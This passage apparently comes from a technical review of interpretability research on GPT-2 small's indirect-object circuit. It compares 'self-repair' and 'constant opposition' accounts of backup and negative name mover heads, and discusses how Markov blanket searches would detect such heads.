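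### The dose experiment on the indirect-object circuit

Ahmad and colleagues then applied doses to two of GPT-2 small's name movers, both in layer 9, using 300 pairs of prompts with the names exchanged. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so the change can reach them.

| Type of head | Heads in later layers | Heads that follow the law | Slopes of those heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name mover | 2 | 1 | −0.89 |
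| Backup name mover | 7 | 5 | −0.02 to −0.13 |
| Name mover | 1 | 1 | −0.05 |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. The backups' slopes add up to only −0.32, even including the two backups that failed the test. That is about a third of the slope of a single negative name mover, a head that earlier research found suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict.

Of the other three heads, two hardly responded, and the second negative name mover had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that this head was reacting to the first negative name mover rather than directly to the name movers. When they applied the same doses to the first negative name mover as well, the second's response became nearly straight, and a line explained 97% of the variance, up from 41%.

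They acknowledge that ten heads in one model cannot show how general the law is. The number of heads that qualify also depends somewhat on the analysis. Two of the seven no longer qualify if the measurements at the normal dose are left out, and all ten qualify if a different reference value is used.

### Where the two accounts conflict

In the self-repair toy model, f jumps to u as soon as x differs from u. A constant opposing effect, f = u − x, gives the same results in the intact model and under complete ablation, so only a partial change to x can distinguish the two.

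| x set to | f with a switch | Output with a switch | f with a constant slope | Output with a constant slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | u | 0 | u |
| u/2 | u | 1.5u | u/2 | u |
| 0 | u | u | u | u |

The half doses in GPT-2 small favour the constant slope, since the lines predicted them well and there was no jump. Gong and colleagues also found support for it, as the backups' response grew gradually when they removed more of the name movers.

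But the lines are averages over many prompts. If each prompt's response jumped at a different dose, and those doses were spread evenly between 1 and −1, the average would still be a straight line. Existing methods could show whether individual responses are gradual or abrupt by plotting single prompts at many doses.

The accounts also agree more than their wording suggests. In the equation from Gong and colleagues' proof, b contributes (1 − q)b, which is linear in q, with slope −1 when b = 1. The perfect dormant backup is therefore also a perfect counterweight, because its constant term exactly cancels its response to the primary set in the intact model. Its effect appears only when the primary set is removed, but the connection that produces the effect is always present. CoAx would rank such a head highly even though no switch is involved.

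The disagreement is about what the heads do before any removal. Ahmad and colleagues describe the reported backup behaviour as the release of opposition already active in the intact model. That fits the first negative name mover, which suppresses the answer in normal use. It fits the backups less well, because Gong and colleagues measured a positive direct contribution of 0.57 from them in the intact model. A negative slope means only that a head helps less when the name movers' signal is strong, so a head with a negative slope can still support the correct answer. The two measurements are not fully comparable, though, because one counts only direct effects and the other counts total effects.

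Both mechanisms could easily operate in one circuit, with negative heads suppressing less and backup heads copying more. McGrath and colleagues saw the same combination in Chinchilla, where one attention layer contributed more and the late MLP layers erased less.

### Dormant and opposing heads in a blanket search

The two accounts predict different results for a Markov blanket search over recorded activations. A perfectly dormant backup has no effect on the output while the name movers are present, so the search need not include it. Leaving it out correctly identifies which heads carry information about the output on natural prompts, but does not show what will happen when someone ablates the name movers.

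An opposing head can be detectable in ordinary data. Let C be the name movers' signal, with variance 1, and let the opposing head be R = −0.5C + e, where e has variance 0.25 and comes from other parts of the network. The output is Y = C + R + noise, where the noise has variance 1. R's own variation raises its covariance with Y by exactly as much as its opposition to C lowers it, so R is independent of Y and a ranking by simple correlation would put it last.

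Grow-Shrink and IAMB would still find R. C has a correlation of 0.41 with Y and enters first. Given C, the partial correlation of R and Y is 0.45, so R enters too. This works only because C does not fully determine R. If R were exactly −0.5C, the two would be redundant and the search would return only one of them.

Self-repair also makes it harder to check the result of a search. If a search returned the three name movers and a researcher ablated them to confirm that they mattered, the margin would fall by 11%, which looks like weak support for the right answer. Also measuring the direct effect, with later heads held at their normal outputs, would help the researcher avoid underrating a correct result. The ordinary ablation is still needed, because the direct effect misses everything a head does through later components. The S-inhibition heads, for example, act mainly by changing where the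 name movers attend.

One could look for dormant backups by running the search twice, once on activations from the intact model and once with the name movers removed. Heads that appear only in the second boundary would be candidate backups. This is the blanket version of CoAx's comparison, and neither Gong and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues tried it. It would face the usual problems with dependent samples and redundant heads. It would also depend on which heads are removed, since Gong and colleagues' matched sets suggest that removing the wrong three would reveal nothing about the backups.
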